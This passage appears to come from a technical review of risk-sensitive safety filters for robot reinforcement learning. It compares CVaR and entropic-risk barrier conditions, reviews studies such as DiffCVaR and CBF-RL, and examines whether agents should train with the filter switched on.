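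Lederer and colleagues attribute the predictive filter's lower reward to its harder search. It has to choose six joint commands for each of ten steps, or 60 numbers, while the risk-sensitive filter chooses only six. They gave the predictive filter 100 candidates per round instead of 10, but it still earned less reward. The risk-sensitive filter did better with these search budgets, but a predictive filter with a better optimiser might perform differently.

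The methods compared also received unequal amounts of tuning. Lederer and colleagues varied both parameters of their own filter but report only one configuration of the predictive filter. The predictive filter's horizon and penalty weight affect the balance between speed and safety, so a fairer test would vary them too. The risk-sensitive filter also benefits from a backup policy and a V that took hundreds of thousands of simulated steps to train.

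The article gives no running times for either method and does not compare the new filter with the earlier confidence-based filter of Curi and colleagues.

Predictive filters have also developed since the 2025 comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit constraint on the uncertainty of the model's predictions. It reports much safer exploration on standard safe-RL benchmarks than with earlier predictive filters based on neural networks.

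### Too few runs to measure rare failures

Risk-sensitive filters are meant to prevent rare failures, which five short runs can easily miss. Suppose each run uses one body mass, and 10% of masses make the robot dangerous. The chance that no run uses such a mass is then 59% for five runs and 73% for the three runs of the 2023 test. The filter samples 100 masses to estimate risk, but this doesn't show how well it performs on robots with those masses.

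Longer runs would add steps without testing new masses. Even if all 500 steps in the five runs were independent, observing no violations would only show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 0.6% per step. The evidence is weaker than that because successive steps of a running robot are far from independent.

A robot can also recover from breaking the speed limit, since it can slow down again and the simulation continues. The test therefore doesn't cover failures the filter can't recover from, such as a fall or a collision.

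### Other experiments

Noorani's 2023 dissertation repeats the first robot test, with three seeds and the same settings, but adds no experiments on the filter. The multi-agent tests by Lederer and colleagues are also simulations. None of these works tests the filter on a physical robot, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of the single-agent results.

In his conclusion, Noorani acknowledges that he ran his experiments only on reinforcement-learning benchmarks and calls for tests in more realistic settings. A useful intermediate step could be to test the filter with body masses far outside the assumed distribution, which would show how it performs when the designer has underestimated the uncertainty. Noorani ran a similar test on policies without a safety filter, training them to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and then testing them with lengths from 0.2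 to 0.8.

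## What changes if the filter uses conditional value-at-risk?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the main alternative to entropic risk, is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. A CVaR filter replaces β and ξ with a single setting, the size of that fraction, which is also an upper bound on the probability of failure at the next step. For a known distribution, this bound is tighter than the entropic one, but it extends less well to many steps.

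### The CVaR barrier condition

Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, start from a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. An action passes their test if

CVaR_q[h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x).

Here q is the tail fraction, for example 5%, and α is the share of the current margin that must remain after the step. Higher h is safer, so the left-hand side is the average of h over the lowest 5% of outcomes.

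If the current state is safe, this condition ensures that the next state is safe with probability above 1 − q. Let C = αh(x) − h(x⁺) be the violation, so the condition is CVaR_q[C] ≤ 0. If C were positive with probability q or more, every outcome in the worst fraction q would be positive, and so would their average, which would contradict the condition. C is therefore positive with probability below q. The result holds for any distribution with a finite mean.

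With h(x) = ξ̄ − V(x) and α = 0, the condition becomes CVaR_q[V(x⁺)] ≤ ξ̄. This condition needs no inner threshold because q already provides the margin.

The condition also applies outside the safe set. If h(x) is −1 and α is 0.9, the worst outcomes must average at least −0.9, so the filter steers the system back toward the safe set. Lederer and colleagues' entropic guarantee, by contrast, holds only up to the outer threshold.

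Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the disturbance takes finitely many values with known probabilities, independently at each step. Their case study is a two-legged robot that walks past obstacles, with the step size as the action. The robot entered the unsafe region both without a filter and with a risk-neutral barrier function, but stayed out of it with the CVaR version. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, by Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, extends the approach to nonlinear systems and to other coherent risk measures, a family that shares CVaR's main mathematical properties.

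### Solving the CVaR filter problem

A filter can compute CVaR without first finding the worst outcomes, because

CVaR_q[C] = min over ζ of ζ + E[max(C − ζ, 0)] / q.

The filter can solve for ζ along with the action. If any ζ makes the expression at most zero, the CVaR is also at most zero. For a linear system with a linear h and finitely many disturbances, all the constraints are linear and the filter is a quadratic program.

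The 2020 version of the paper applies this formula to h instead of to the violation. The formula then averages the best outcomes, although the text defines CVaR by the worst. Suppose h is 1 with probability 90% and −5 with probability 10%. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes is −5, but the printed formula gives 1. The error also makes the optimisation look harder than it is, because the constraint is no longer convex and Ahmadi and colleagues use a special solver for it. As printed, their program wouldn't restrict the robot at all, because a large enough ζ satisfies the constraint for every action. The robot did avoid the obstacles, so the code presumably differed from the text.

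When h comes from a learned V, the problem is generally non-convex with either risk measure, and the filter needs a random search like the one used on the running robot.

### How tight is the bound?

In the earlier example, V(x⁺) is normal with mean 8 and variance 1, and the outer threshold is 12. For a normal variable, CVaR is the mean plus k standard deviations, where k depends only on q. The smallest q that satisfies the condition is about 0.00008, where k = 4. The table compares this value with the earlier bounds.

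| What the filter uses | Certified chance of leaving in one step | Certified safety over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact normal probability | 0.003% | 97% |
| CVaR | 0.008% | 92% |
| Entropic risk, best β | 0.034% | 71% |
| Mean and variance only | 5.9% | below 0.1% |
| Mean only, with V never negative | 67% | below 0.1% |

CVaR never gives a looser one-step bound than entropic risk. Since s ≤ exp(s − 1) for every number s, the formula with ζ leads to

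CVaR_q[C] ≤ R_β[C] + (1/β) log(1/q)

for every β. The right-hand side is the quantity that the adaptive filter of Lederer and colleagues compares with ξ̄. Any action that entropic risk certifies at level q therefore passes the CVaR test at level q as well.

The bounds from CVaR and entropic risk differ most when bad outcomes have a heavy tail, meaning their probability falls slowly with their size. Suppose V(x⁺) exceeds 8 + y with probability 1/(1 + y)³. The true probability of exceeding 12 is 0.8%, and CVaR certifies an upper bound of 2.7%. Entropic risk is infinite for every β, so it gives no useful bound. If the safety cost has an upper limit, so does V, and entropic risk is finite but may still be too large to help.

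### Severity, scale and samples

The tradeoff is that CVaR is less sensitive than entropic risk to rare disasters. For example, an accident with a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 0.01% adds only 2 to the CVaR at q = 5%, so a filter with a threshold of 3 accepts the action. The entropic risk at β = 1 is about 991. Accepting the action is consistent with a 5% limit on the probability of failure, but a designer who cares how bad the failure is may prefer entropic risk.

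Choosing q is easier than choosing β, because a q of 5% means the same thing on every system, while a suitable β depends on the scale of the cost.

Sampling error affects CVaR estimates less than entropic ones, but it still affects them. In the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of V = 10, the 5% CVaR estimated from 100 samples averages almost exactly its true value of 2, while the entropic estimate is too low on average. Both estimates are still zero whenever no sample contains the bad outcome. With 100 samples, every q of 1% or less gives the same estimate, which is the worst sample. Certifying a 0.008% tail requires about 12,000 samples to get even one in that tail on average.

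### Many steps

Ahmadi and colleagues extend their condition to many steps by nesting CVaRs. They take the CVaR of h over the last step, then the CVaR of that result over the step before, and so on back to the start. If the condition holds at every state, the nested value after t steps is at least αᵗh(x₀), which is never negative for a system that starts in the safe set. They call such a system CVaR-safe.

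Applying the one-step argument at each layer shows that the system is in the safe set at step t with probability at least (1 − q)ᵗ. At q = 5%, this lower bound is 36% after 20 steps. A system with unbounded noise can be CVaR-safe for all time and still be certain to leave the safe set eventually.

Nesting is also pessimistic. If 100 independent disturbances each have a standard deviation of 1, the 5% CVaR of their sum is about 21. The nested version adds 2.06 at every step and reaches 206.

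Entropic risk composes much better, because the logarithm of one layer cancels the exponential of the next. The nested entropic risk over t steps is simply the entropic risk of the final outcome. Suppose the multi-agent condition of Lederer and colleagues, −R_β[−h(x⁺)] ≥ αh(x) + ε, held at every state, including unsafe ones. The chance of being outside the set at step t would then be at most

exp(−β(αᵗh(x₀) + ε(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α))).

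With β = 10, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.9, these chances add up to about 0.7% over 100 steps, even for a system that starts at the edge, compared with up to 49% from multiplying one-step bounds. The requirement is demanding, since the backup policy has to drive h up towards ε/(1 − α) = 5 from everywhere. But the result shows that entropic risk can be the better measure over a long run, even though it is looser for a single step.

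*Safety Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the name "risk-aware control barrier function" for a third approach. This approach directly bounds the chance of becoming unsafe at any time in a finite interval, using results on how often a random process crosses a level.

Neither CVaR nor entropic risk solves the problem of a model that is unknown but stays the same at every step. In the example with 100 models, let h be 1 in safe states and −1 in the unsafe one. At each numbered state, one model in 100 leads to the unsafe state, so h averages 0.6 over the worst 5% of outcomes. With α = 0.5, the condition holds everywhere, but the second step still always fails.

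### When the distribution is only partly known

The method in *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Kishida, 2023) needs only the mean and covariance of the next state. A Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a state from noisy measurements, supplies both. The safety test uses the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and covariance could have. For a single quantity, this is √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean. At q = 5%, that is 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.06 for a normal distribution.

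Mestres and colleagues drop CVaR and limit the probability itself. Their condition is

P(h(x⁺) ≥ αh(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

and if it holds throughout the safe set, the system stays there for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. This is a limit on value-at-risk, so every action that passes the CVaR test with q = δ passes this one too. Mestres and colleagues criticise CVaR filters as conservative in practice and tractable only for a small class of systems.

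Checking the paper's own condition exactly would require the full distribution, so the paper offers four substitutes. The first uses the mean and an upper limit on h, and the second uses the mean and variance. The third uses recorded disturbances to compare a sample average with a safety margin, and the fourth, the scenario approach, requires the action to be safe under every recorded disturbance. The mean-and-variance test has the same formula as Kishida's worst-case CVaR, so it is stricter than a CVaR test with a known distribution, which weakens the criticism.

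The scenario approach makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With a one-dimensional disturbance, it needs 113 samples for δ = 10% at 99% confidence. But δ = 10% certifies only a 12% probability of staying safe over 20 steps. Certifying a 99% probability over 20 steps would take about 22,000 samples at the same confidence per step.

In simulation, Mestres and colleagues sent a model of a four-legged robot down a corridor 400 times with each test. All four tests led to far fewer failures than the guarantee allowed. The tradeoff was that no action passed the tests once the noise grew large enough, which happened at a standard deviation of 0.03 for the test based on the mean and 0.21 for the scenario approach. The scenario approach took 80 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 4 for the others.

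They then ran the sample-average test on a real Unitree GO2 robot, which had to cross a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. The filter succeeded in four of five runs, while the robot consistently left the safe set without a filter or with one that ignored the disturbance. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from 28% to over 99%. The filter also relied on 5,000 steps of data from the same course and on an external camera system that tracked the robot's position.

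In *Risk Aware Safe Control with Cooperative Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that they implemented and validated a CVaR filter on a physical vehicle. The filter combines data from several sensing sources into one distribution of an obstacle's position and applies CVaR to samples from that distribution.

### When the law of motion is learned

Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over possible laws of motion and update it with data. Unlike the one-step risk tests, they can treat the true law as a single unknown that stays fixed.

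Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, apply this to systems whose motion follows from an energy function. They assume that the general form of the equations is known and learn the energy function with a Gaussian process. The learned function determines where the safe set lies, so they build a smaller set that is inside the true safe set with probability at least 1 − η₁. It also determines how the system moves, so they require the barrier condition to hold for every motion in a region that contains the true motion with probability at least 1 − η₂.

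The total guarantee is at least 1 − (η₁ + η₂). With η₁ = 2% and η₂ = 3%, for example, it is at least 95%, and the designer can decide how to divide the 5%. The chance of a wrong model is counted only once, rather than at every step. In tests on a mass on a spring, the filter preserved safety with few and noisy observations. The paper reports no test on a running robot, which is a far more complex system.

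*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) uses CVaR differently, as a penalty in the objective for planning a whole sequence of actions. The penalty only encourages caution, so a separate validation step checks the plan against the distribution over dynamics, hidden states and future disturbances. If the plan falls short of the desired probability of safety, the method adjusts the weight of the penalty and plans again. The guarantee comes from the validation, so it depends on how good the designer's initial distribution over models is, not on how well CVaR approximates the risk.

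In *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, Liao and Yang (2026) also correct for a wrong model. They take the direction of control from a simple vehicle model and use statistics of the vehicle's measured response to account for the model's errors.

### DiffCVaR: learning how much risk to accept

A fixed q can be too strict in a dense crowd, where the filter may find no action, and too loose elsewhere. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy to choose the risk level. A small robot must drive through a crowd of moving obstacles without a collision.

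At each step, a neural network takes in the positions and velocities of the robot and the obstacles. It outputs a nominal action and, for each obstacle, a risk level q and an extra safety distance. The filter then solves a quadratic program for the nearest action that satisfies the CVaR conditions for the three closest obstacles.

The program stays simple because of how it models the obstacles. Each may continue forwards or swerve left or right, and its motion is normally distributed in each of these cases. The filter requires

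μ − kσ ≥ 0

in every case, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of dh/dt + κh. The action changes μ but not σ, so the constraint is linear in the action. The factor k is 2.06 at q = 5%, 1.50 at 17% and 0.80 at 50%, so a higher q lets the robot pass closer.

Training requires the effect of each network output on the final action. Suppose one constraint, a·u ≥ b, is binding. The filter's output is then

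u = u_nom + a(b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖².

When a constraint binds, the filter cancels any change in the nominal action along the direction a and passes on changes in other directions. Lowering the risk level q or increasing the safety distance raises b, which pushes the action along a. Because these effects have exact derivatives, the training algorithm can trace a good or bad result back to the network's three outputs, which are the nominal action, q and the safety distance. When no constraint binds, q has no effect on the action, so the network learns nothing about q through the filter at that step.

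### What the crowd simulations found

The simulated area measured 12 by 12 metres and contained 20 obstacles of radius 0.4 metres. The obstacles moved at up to 1.5 metres per second, as fast as the robot. Wang, Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes per method. They also tested some methods with 30 obstacles and with obstacles of radius 0.5 metres, neither of which occurred in training. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

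| Method | 20 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR filter, level adjusted by a hand-written rule | 52.0% | not reported | not reported |
| CVaR filter, fixed level | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Barrier filter that ignores noise | 57.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 58.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| The same, with a CVaR filter added after training | 65.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
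| BarrierNet, trained through a filter that ignores noise | 83.2% | not reported | not reported |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.2% |

The remaining baselines were ORCA, a rule-based collision-avoidance method, which reached 52.6%, and versions of the crowd-navigation method CrowdNav++, which reached at most 68.6% with a filter.

The risk level accounts for only part of DiffCVaR's lead. Wang, Kim and colleagues switched off DiffCVaR's components one at a time and remeasured the success rate after each change.

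| | Learned safety distance | Fixed safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk levels | 97.0% | 85.4% |
| Fixed risk level | 92.0% | 84.8% |

Without any filter, the policy still succeeded in 80.4% of episodes, compared with 58.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of that difference probably comes from the policy's graph-based description of the crowd, which DiffCVaR also uses. Adding a CVaR filter with both settings fixed raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points, and learning the safety distance raised it by another 7.

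The results for speed are inconsistent. For the full method with 20 obstacles, successful runs took 6.86 seconds on average in the main comparison but 14.42 seconds in the test of components, with a 97.0% success rate in both. If the longer time is right, the robot achieved much of its safety by waiting or taking detours, since the version without a filter needed only 6.36 seconds.

The formal guarantee doesn't explain the high success rate. The risk levels for the three obstacles may add up to 50% per step. For normal distributions the true limit is lower, about 20% if the three levels are equal. Over a 6.86-second run of 69 steps, a 20% limit certifies a success probability of about one in five million. Certifying a 97% success rate would require a limit of about 0.04% per step. The filter also relaxes its constraints when no action satisfies them, and it received the exact distribution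 of the obstacles' motion from the simulator. Wang, Kim and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot, where it would have to estimate that distribution.

### Should the risk level change?

The argument for a changing level is that it can give more of a run's total risk budget to the steps that need it. Suppose a designer allows a 1% chance of failure over 100 steps, and the robot is close to an obstacle in only ten of them. A fixed level has to be 0.01% per step. A changing level could allow 0.1% in each of the ten difficult steps and almost nothing in the others.

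How much this helps depends on the tail. For a normal distribution, going from 0.01% to 0.1% reduces the required margin only from 3.96 to 3.37 standard deviations. If the filter has just the mean and variance, the margin drops from 100 to 32 standard deviations.

The multi-step bound still holds under such changes as long as the filter picks each level before the disturbance occurs and the levels stay within the budget. A rule that loosens q whenever no action passes puts no such limit on the levels. It can raise q to 100%, which reduces conditional value-at-risk to the plain average, and it does so where the robot is in most danger.

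The evidence that varying the risk level helps is mixed. In DiffCVaR, learned risk levels raised the success rate by 5.0 points when the safety distance was also learned, more than chance would explain in 500 independent episodes. With a fixed safety distance, they raised it by only 0.6 points. The hand-written rule did 2.6 points worse than a fixed risk level. Both of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Wang, Kim and colleagues report only one fixed risk level, 50%, so a stricter one might have come closer to the learned levels.

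Another option is to keep the risk level fixed and adapt the barrier condition. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) adjusts the rate at which the system may use up its margin, which is the constant κ in the example of the car and the cliff. At 50 metres from the edge and 20 metres per second, κ = 0.5 requires braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, κ = 1 requires 2.5, and κ = 2 lets the car hold its speed. Raising κ allows faster progress but can leave the filter without a feasible action later.

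Their method generates many candidate values during the run, and an ensemble of neural networks predicts how safe and how fast each would be over a short horizon. It rejects a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much, which probably means the situation is unlike the training data. It then applies a CVaR test to the predicted risk, with an allowance for errors in the predicted distribution, and selects the fastest remaining candidate. The disagreement check needs to come first because a network can predict low risk with great confidence in a situation that was absent from its training data.

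Kim and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known. They prove that the system stays safe if each chosen value is valid over its horizon and the horizons overlap, but the networks only estimate whether this is so. In simulations of wheeled robots, quadrotors and a winged aircraft that takes off vertically, the method was less conservative than fixed values and kept collisions low. They report no hardware tests.

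*Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds auxiliary variables to the barrier condition to make it more likely that some action satisfies it under a coherent risk measure such as CVaR.

A changing level is easiest to justify when something limits it, such as a budget for the whole run or a check before each change takes effect. Without either, a fixed level is easier to certify.

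## Should the agent train with the filter switched on?

In the original algorithm, Lederer and colleagues train the nominal policy without the filter and add the filter only on the real system. A designer can instead switch the filter on during training, so that the agent learns to work around its corrections. In published experiments, agents trained this way usually earn more reward under the filter, but they can also come to depend on it and fail badly if someone switches it off.

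### The cost of adding the filter late

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal in 10 seconds over a narrow bridge or in 20 seconds by a detour, and the filter rejects the bridge as too dangerous. A policy trained without the filter has learned to take the bridge. When the filter stops the robot there, the policy keeps proposing to drive on, so the robot never arrives. An agent that trains with the filter on learns that it cannot cross the bridge and takes the detour.

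In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured a milder form of this drawback on a simulated quadrotor drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight, but its permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure. It earned up to 1 point per time step for staying close to the path, for a maximum of 250. The predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead and allowed for model errors up to a fixed size.

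A policy trained without the filter averaged 222.1 points on its own and 200.2 when the filter was added. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the filter kept the drone away from the ends of the figure. But a policy trained and tested with the filter averaged 214.1, recovering about 14 of the 22 lost points. Adding the filter only after training also made the controls jerkier, because the policy kept pushing against the constraints. A measure of how abruptly the commands changed was 16.4 for that policy and 7.5 for the one trained with the filter.

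Training without the filter can also recover much of the loss. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalised constraint violations during unfiltered training, and the best of the resulting policies averaged 210.3 points once they added the filter. That is 3.8 points below the policy trained with the filter, a small gap given that results for each policy varied by about 14 points.

### A decision process with the filter inside

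*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually reach. The paper requires the system to avoid failure with certainty. Its analysis uses the largest invariant set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every possible next state is also in this set.

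A perfect filter is one that always outputs a safe action and leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is already safe. The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes u in state x, the system carries out the filter's output φ(x, u), and the agent receives the reward for that action.

Let W(x) be the highest expected return available from state x in the filtered process. It satisfies

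W(x) = max over all proposals u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE[W(x⁺)] },

where r is the reward and x⁺ is the state that follows φ(x, u). A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others. Maximising over proposals is therefore the same as maximising over safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy in the original, unfiltered process. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best filtered policy earns as much as the best safe policy. A policy that is within some small amount ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy when the same filter runs in use.

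The theorem also guarantees that the system never fails during training if every run starts in the invariant set. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one, as long as its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

The proof doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Switching to the backup policy gives the same best return as choosing the nearest safe action, although the agent may learn at a different speed. Oh and colleagues call their result a complete separation of safety and performance, because the agent needs no information about the filter. But the agent still has to train with the filter on. The theorem doesn't cover the robot that learned to take the bridge before the designer added the filter.

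### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. They used two approximate filters, both based on a learned backup policy:

- The value-based filter checks a learned safety value and switches to the backup policy if the value is too low.
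- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action if the car comes almost to a stop without an accident.

Each agent trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some because its network made errors, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. These were SAC, with each episode ending at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

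Both kinds of filtered agent matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods, although the paper shows returns only as curves. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the highest returns. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on actions that lead into the wall.

The best safe return for these tasks is unknown, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents reached it. The experiment also didn't include an SAC agent that received the filter only after training, so it can't show how much the timing matters. The count of zero violations covers only the task policy. The backup policy needed another 2 million training steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because the CPO networks had 64 neurons per layer and the SAC networks had 256.

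### Does the theorem cover a risk-sensitive filter?

Unlike a perfect filter, a risk-sensitive filter accepts some actions that have a small chance of failure and rejects some that are completely safe. If the robot has a 0.5% chance of falling off the bridge, the filter might still let it cross. The robot would then save 10 seconds on each trip but fall about once in 200 trips. If the bridge is safe but the filter's model is uncertain, the filter may reject it, and no amount of training will recover the lost 10 seconds.

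The theorem doesn't apply when the noise is unbounded and the safe set is bounded, because the invariant set is then empty and the theorem requires it to contain at least one state.

Part of the proof still applies to risk-sensitive filters. For any fixed filter, maximising over proposals is the same as maximising over the actions the filter can output. The best policy in the filtered process therefore achieves the same return as the best policy that uses only those actions. For a risk-sensitive filter with a hard constraint, these are the actions that pass the risk test. V, β and ξ must stay the same throughout, and the filter needs a fixed rule for states where no action passes. An unknown body mass that stays fixed during a run breaks another assumption, because the observed state alone no longer determines the probabilities of the next state.

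The promise of safe training becomes much weaker. In the earlier worked example, the one-step bound was 0.034%. Over 150,000 training steps, with a reset after each exit, this allows an average of about 50 exits from the outer set. These exits are harmless in simulation, but they could make training on a real robot unacceptable.

Training can also make the filter's errors more common. As calculated earlier, a filter that uses 100 samples has a 37% chance of missing an outcome that has a 1% probability. If an action with this hidden risk earns more reward than the safe alternatives, and the reward barely reflects the rare accident, the agent learns to propose the action at every opportunity. If the filter draws new samples at each step, the action has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

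### When different proposals become the same action

Suppose the filter accepts actions up to 2, and the best of these is 1. If the agent proposes 3 or 10, the filter replaces either one with 2. The agent receives the same next state and reward in both cases, so it can't learn from them that 3 is closer to a good action than 10 is.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare its effects in two ways of training. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy, as DiffCVaR does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. Aliasing can stop the agent from finding the best policy, but it doesn't lower that policy's return.

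If the filter is part of the environment, the agent should assign every proposal beyond the boundary the same value as the action 2. Perfectly accurate estimates would give it no reason to lower its proposal from 10. In practice the agent often still learns, because a neural network's estimates for these proposals are rarely all equal. If the filter is part of the policy, the training algorithm has to differentiate through it. The filter's output doesn't change when the proposal moves from 10 to 9, so the derivative is zero however accurate the value estimate is.

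A common remedy is to subtract a correction penalty from the reward,

w‖u − φ(x, u)‖²,

where w sets its strength. With w = 1, a proposal of 10 costs 64 points and a proposal of 3 costs only 1, so the agent has a reason to move towards the boundary. Once exploration produces some proposals below 2, the ordinary reward can guide the agent to the best action. But too strong a penalty can make the agent avoid good actions near the boundary.

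Markgraf and colleagues compared both ways of training on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point robot among obstacles and a building's energy system, training each agent seven times. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy always proposes the same action in a given state, the two approaches performed similarly on the pendulum when no remedy was applied. On the other three tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better, and several agents with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

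They then tried two remedies for the filter inside the policy. One penalises the size of the current correction. The other trains a second value network to predict the penalties for future corrections as well. With the better remedy on each task, these agents matched or outperformed agents that trained with the filter in the environment and a correction penalty, but they took 3 to 12 times as long to train. These comparisons use the best of four penalty strengths for each method, so a designer without time for tuning may see smaller gains.

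The two ways of training produce identical updates for A2C, an algorithm with a random policy and a value estimate that depends only on the state. Correction penalties greatly improved A2C's results on the pendulum and quadrotor, where the safest behaviour is also good for the task. The penalties slightly worsened results for the point robot, whose best route passes close to the obstacles.

The training data also have to record the right action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that correcting actions generally disrupts Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, but that a simple alternative avoids the problem. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, need only simple corrections. For a policy that samples its actions, Markgraf and colleagues use a result from that paper to base the update on the probability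 of the proposed action instead of the executed one. If the agent proposes 10 and the filter replaces it with 2, the update changes the probability of proposing 10.

It is more practical to treat the running robot's entropic-risk filter as part of the environment, because the filter finds its output by random search, which gives the training algorithm no derivative to use. The set of actions that pass the risk test can also have gaps, so the nearest passing action may jump when the proposed action changes slightly. Markgraf and colleagues exclude such jumps by assuming that the safe actions form a convex set.

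### Dependence on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed ordinary training by filtering the agent's actions, penalising corrections, and starting every run from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. Combining all three changes gave the best results. The table compares agents trained this way with agents trained without any of the changes. The weight in the first column is the strength of the correction penalty.

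| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

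The policy with the highest return under the filter was almost useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return by 3.4 points, but the resulting policies kept their performance when they flew without the filter. They still broke constraints without it.

Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, but the fastest-learning filtered agent reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh as many steps as the fastest-learning unfiltered agent.

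On a real drone, the best filtered agent averaged 316.1 out of 375 over five flights. An agent trained without a filter or a penalty reached 263.5 when it flew with the filter, but one trained with a violation penalty of 1 reached 311.7. As in the simulation, the penalty accounted for most of the improvement. The filter allowed for model errors of up to 0.0515, but the largest measured error was 0.1267, so the filter's worst-case guarantee did not cover every measured error.

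In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a policy to work without its filter. During training, a barrier-function filter corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalises proposed actions that violate the barrier condition or differ from the filter's output. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the success rates.

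| Training | With filter in use | Without filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, an agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent with no safety training. The barrier reward prevented most of this dependence on the filter. Agents trained with the reward alone had a success rate of 91.9%, compared with 92.7% for those trained with both the reward and the filter, a gap that chance could easily explain. Training with the filter as well helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances, raising the success rate from 87.6% to 91.7%.

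Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the agent trained with both, from 1.0% to 7.3%. The study didn't include an agent that received the filter only after ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues also took policies trained with both components and ran them without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained with neither component stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for these tests, so they show that the method can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

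A policy's dependence on the filter is a problem even if the filter always stays on, because the filter can miss dangerous actions. Suppose an ordinary policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of the situations where that action is available, and the filter misses the danger 37% of the time. The robot then carries out the action in about 0.4% of those situations. With a dependent policy that always proposes the action, the robot would carry it out in 37% of them.

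### Training with a barrier reward alone

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, leave out the filter. They simulate connected vehicles at a four-way intersection and calculate how well the vehicles' combined actions satisfy the barrier conditions for avoiding one another and the edges of the road. The penalty is zero when a condition is satisfied and otherwise grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 1.

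Xu and Alrifaee compared this reward with two common alternatives, one based on distance and one on the time left before a collision. In 60-second tests, the vehicles earned 1 point for each successful crossing, lost 1 for each collision, and lost a small amount for uncomfortable driving. The last column shows how strongly a barrier-function filter would have corrected the highest-scoring policy. They calculated these corrections but did not apply them.

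| Safety reward | Mean score across settings | Best score | Filter correction for best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier conditions | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

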